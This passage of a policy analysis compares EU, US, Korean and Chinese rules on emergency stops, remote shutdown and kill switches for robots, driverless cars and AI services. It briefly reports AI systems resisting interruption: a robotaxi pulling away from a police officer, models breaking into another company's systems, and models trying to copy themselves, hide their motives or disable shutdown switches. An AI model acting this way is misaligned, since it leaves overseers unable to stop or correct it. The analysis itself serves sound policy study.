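| Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment | No | Only indirectly | Since August 1, 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | Yes, where misuse could cause a hazard | From January 20, 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Yes, including the maker's cloud service | From December 11, 2027 |
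| Requirements based on Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act | Yes, for high-risk AI | Yes, for high-risk AI | By August 2, 2028 |

A robot sold in December 2026 therefore needs an emergency stop, but no EU law clearly requires its maker to secure it against attackers. The radio rules protect privacy and communication networks and guard against fraud (Product Compliance Institute, 2025). Following them may well secure the robot's radio, but they don't address physical safety.

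The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) will fill much of this gap. It covers nearly all products with software or a data connection, and any cloud service from the maker that a product needs for one of its functions. Makers will have to prevent unauthorized access, protect commands against manipulation, keep essential functions available during an attack and supply security updates. Since September 11, 2026, they have already had to alert the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a flaw in their products.

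Once the Machinery Regulation applies, three groups of people could stop the humanoid, and the Regulation treats them differently.

The emergency stop for workers beside the robot must be quickly accessible, so a maker could hardly require a password to use it.

The warehouse's supervisor may use the remote function only to stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position. This comes close to a stop-only channel, although someone who took it over could also restart the robot. The function must work only while the supervisor can see the robot and its surroundings, directly or through cameras, and while the robot's protective devices are working. These conditions are sensible for a remote start, but read literally, they also apply to a remote stop, so a supervisor whose camera has failed could not stop a robot that nobody can see.

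Another provision reduces this danger by requiring that the robot be unable to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. If a lost camera counts as inactivity, the robot stops by itself. But if the supervisory function runs through the maker's cloud, an outage or attack there would halt the robots in every warehouse the maker supplies. A warehouse can avoid this by running the supervisory function on site.

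The third group is the maker's staff. An employee who halts a thousand humanoids after a bad update cannot watch the area around each one, so the supervisory rules fit a fleet command poorly. The Regulation has no separate rules for a stop by the maker and does not limit how many robots one command may affect.

For nearly eleven months in 2027, the Machinery Regulation's security rules will apply without the Cyber Resilience Act, and industry has objected to this timing. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), from CECIMO, an association of machine tool makers, asks the Commission to postpone the main security requirements until the two laws can apply together. It argues that the rules are unclear, that the technical standards for meeting them would arrive only in late 2026, and that companies would have to comply twice. CECIMO's position paper, *Request for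 postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), adds a concern that people may interpret the requirements differently.

The associations also wanted more time for the AI provisions, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed both delays and argued that the Cyber Resilience Act would not fully cover the same requirements.

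The unions have the better argument about substance, because only the Machinery Regulation ties security to whether someone could get hurt. The industry's complaint about late standards is also fair. In July, the Commission proposed giving the drafters of the Cyber Resilience Act's standards two more months, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026). The Omnibus amended the Machinery Regulation that same month but did not change the January date.

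### Cars and the officials who direct them

Carmakers have had a security law for longer. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires carmakers to show that they manage cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life and have assessed the risks of each model. The regulation requires them to protect any remote stop a car has, but doesn't require cars to have one.

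The EU exempts vehicles covered by this regulation from the Cyber Resilience Act to avoid duplication. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) extends the exemption to certain vehicles in the category that includes motorcycles. The United States does not apply the UN regulation.

American states have been more concerned with who may give orders to a driverless car. In 2022, a robotaxi run by Cruise pulled away from a San Francisco police officer who had stopped it. Cruise said the car was moving to a safer place. Among 1,213 cases, Perez counts this as one of only two in which an AI system resisted interruption.

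Texas lets its motor vehicle department suspend or revoke an unsafe driverless vehicle's authorization, or restrict how the vehicle operates. These powers can keep a vehicle off the road in the future, but they can't clear one that is currently blocking a fire engine.

California's Assembly Bill 1777, enacted in 2024, addresses that problem. From July 2026, it lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking out an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its driverless cars to leave or avoid that area. This could have helped in the San Francisco blackout, at least with cars that could still drive. The officials never control a car themselves, but a false message could send a whole fleet out of a neighborhood, so the company needs a reliable way to check who sent it.

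### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main federal proposal in the United States is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

1. It operates an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power.
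2. It makes the system available to others, for example as an online service.
3. It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

Such a company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents would include unintended behavior that killed at least ten people or cost at least $100 million, sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, and a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer did not intend. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm, but the bill requires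 an incident to have happened already.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in effect in the meantime, and if the Secretary did not answer, the request would count as refused. A federal appeals court could then review the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company with $500 million in annual revenue could owe that entire amount after 25 days.

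The bill thus has detailed rules on whether someone must be able to stop the system, but it doesn't require the company to secure its shutdown controls. An attacker who blocked a shutdown would cause a covered incident, but one who triggered a needless shutdown might not. The Secretary would have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, and these could cover security. The bill also has no rules on when a system may restart.

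Few robot makers would meet the revenue threshold, but the companies that supply their AI models might. If a thousand robots relied on one model over the internet to plan their actions, an order to stop that model would leave them all unable to plan at the same time. The bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move to a backup system. It doesn't require machines that depend on the model to reach a safe state before it is stopped. The company wouldn't have to notify users until it received the order, and then only as far as practicable.

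Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation, and Perez reported in October that it had one cosponsor and was before a House subcommittee. In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which included a similar duty, but the governor vetoed the bill.

### Emergency shutdown in South Korea and the rules in China

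Article 60 of South Korea's 2020 Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets the head of any central government agency ask a developer, provider or user of technology covered by the Act to activate an "emergency shutdown" if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

But the law only lets the science minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function. A company that never built one might argue that it has good cause for not using it. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no organization to support it, would work in an emergency. Article 60 sets no security requirements for the shutdown. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, adds no shutdown duty but provides for research into how companies could implement the existing one.

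The plan for humanoid robots that China's industry ministry published in 2023 is a policy for developing the industry, not a binding safety rule. The binding Chinese rules in Perez's survey concern online services. One set, in force since July 2026, covers "human-like interactive" AI services such as companion chatbots. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Under non-binding guidelines from May 2026, providers should maintain human control and set up ways to intervene in an emergency. The draft Chinese standard that would require self-driving systems to handle a lost connection by themselves is closer to what a robot needs.

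### What forty AI instruments leave out

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping it possible. The table shows what can be stopped under each of the seven.

| Instrument | What it can halt | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A running system, or its sale | The human overseer or the business using it; authorities decide on sale and recall |
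| South Korea's informatization law | A running system | The head of any central agency |
| Vietnam's AI law | A running system, or its sale | The developer or provider, or a state agency |
| South Korea's AI law | A company's provision of a system that breaks safety duties | The science minister, after an investigation |
| China's generative AI rules | Illegal content, or a service | The provider or regulators |
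| China's rules on human-like AI | A service | The provider or regulators |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee's use of a system that no longer labels its output | The company that licensed it |

Only the first three apply to a system while it is running. Even fewer apply to robots, because the Omnibus changed the law so that Article 14 no longer applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery.

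Perez finds that even these laws leave three matters largely open:

- **Who may order a stop.** The AI Act gives no public authority power over the stop button. Authorities can order a company to fix, withdraw or recall a system, and a recall can include disabling it, but the company may have up to 15 working days. Vietnam's law is the clearest, because after a serious incident the developer must act and a state agency can also require a suspension.
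- **On what evidence.** The company usually judges for itself whether the danger is great enough. Under the AI Act, a business must suspend its use of a system if it has reason to think that following the instructions may be dangerous. But the provider writes those instructions, and the business normally cannot inspect the model. Bystanders have almost no role, although on an escalator they are the people the law relies on.
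- **When the system may restart.** None of the forty gives complete rules on this. They also don't define a safe state or set the order in which a company should shut down the parts of a system.

Perez's survey leaves out the Machinery Regulation and laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes. This scope is reasonable for a study of AI governance, but the resulting count understates what the law requires of robots. The Regulation settles two of the three matters for a single machine. Anyone who sees a danger may press the emergency stop without having to prove anything. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, although a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself after other kinds of stops if that creates no hazard.

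Perez's criticism still holds for a whole fleet. If a maker halts every humanoid of one model because two have fallen on people, the Regulation's rules on stopping don't cover what evidence the maker needed, whether a warehouse may refuse, or who decides that the robots are safe to use again.

In 2025, Perlo and colleagues looked at embodied AI more broadly and found gaps in American, EU and British policy. They argued that existing rules for robots suit machines whose behavior stays the same after testing, not ones that act with great autonomy and keep learning. They also found that the AI Act and the machinery rules overlapped in confusing ways. They called for mandatory testing and certification, clearer rules on who pays for harm, and industry standards to provide guidance until legislation catches up.

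The EU has since dealt with part of Perlo and colleagues' objection. The Omnibus reduces the overlap, and the Machinery Regulation, adopted before their paper but not yet in effect, does not allow a learning machine to change its own settings in ways that could create a hazard. The regulation also requires makers to assess how a machine's behavior may evolve, but only for changes they can foresee and intend when they sell the machine. A new AI model that the maker installs two years later may fall outside that assessment, so the objection still partly holds.

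### Do robots need a stop law of their own?

The case against a special law is strongest in Europe because the Machinery Regulation already requires a stop function and protection for it, whether or not AI controls the machine. A second law could define a safe state differently and force manufacturers to prove the same thing twice. The EU accepted this reasoning when it moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, from EUROGIP, a French organization concerned with occupational risks, describes this change as giving priority to a sector-specific approach.

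Supporters of a specific duty can answer that product law mainly sets requirements for a machine when it goes on sale, while many decisions about a remote stop come later. A maker may add a cloud stop in an update, sell the company that holds the keys, or need to stop every robot of one model within the hour. Perez favors a duty to maintain the means of stopping, and that duty would continue after the sale. The argument is stronger in the United States, which has no general counterpart to the Machinery Regulation.

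A badly written duty could make matters worse, though, by requiring companies to build a powerful control without requiring them to secure it, which is the danger Nvidia described. It might also rely on the AI's cooperation. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives or disable the switch.

On balance, Europe needs additions to its machinery rules more than a separate stop law. The Commission could use the requirements it must write by August 2028 to cover stops triggered by a robot's maker, including who may order one for a whole fleet and what must happen before the robots restart. The United States needs a new duty for robot makers, but the AI Kill Switch Act would reach few of them. Its sponsors could at least add a requirement to authenticate shutdown commands, to avoid creating a new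 target for attackers.
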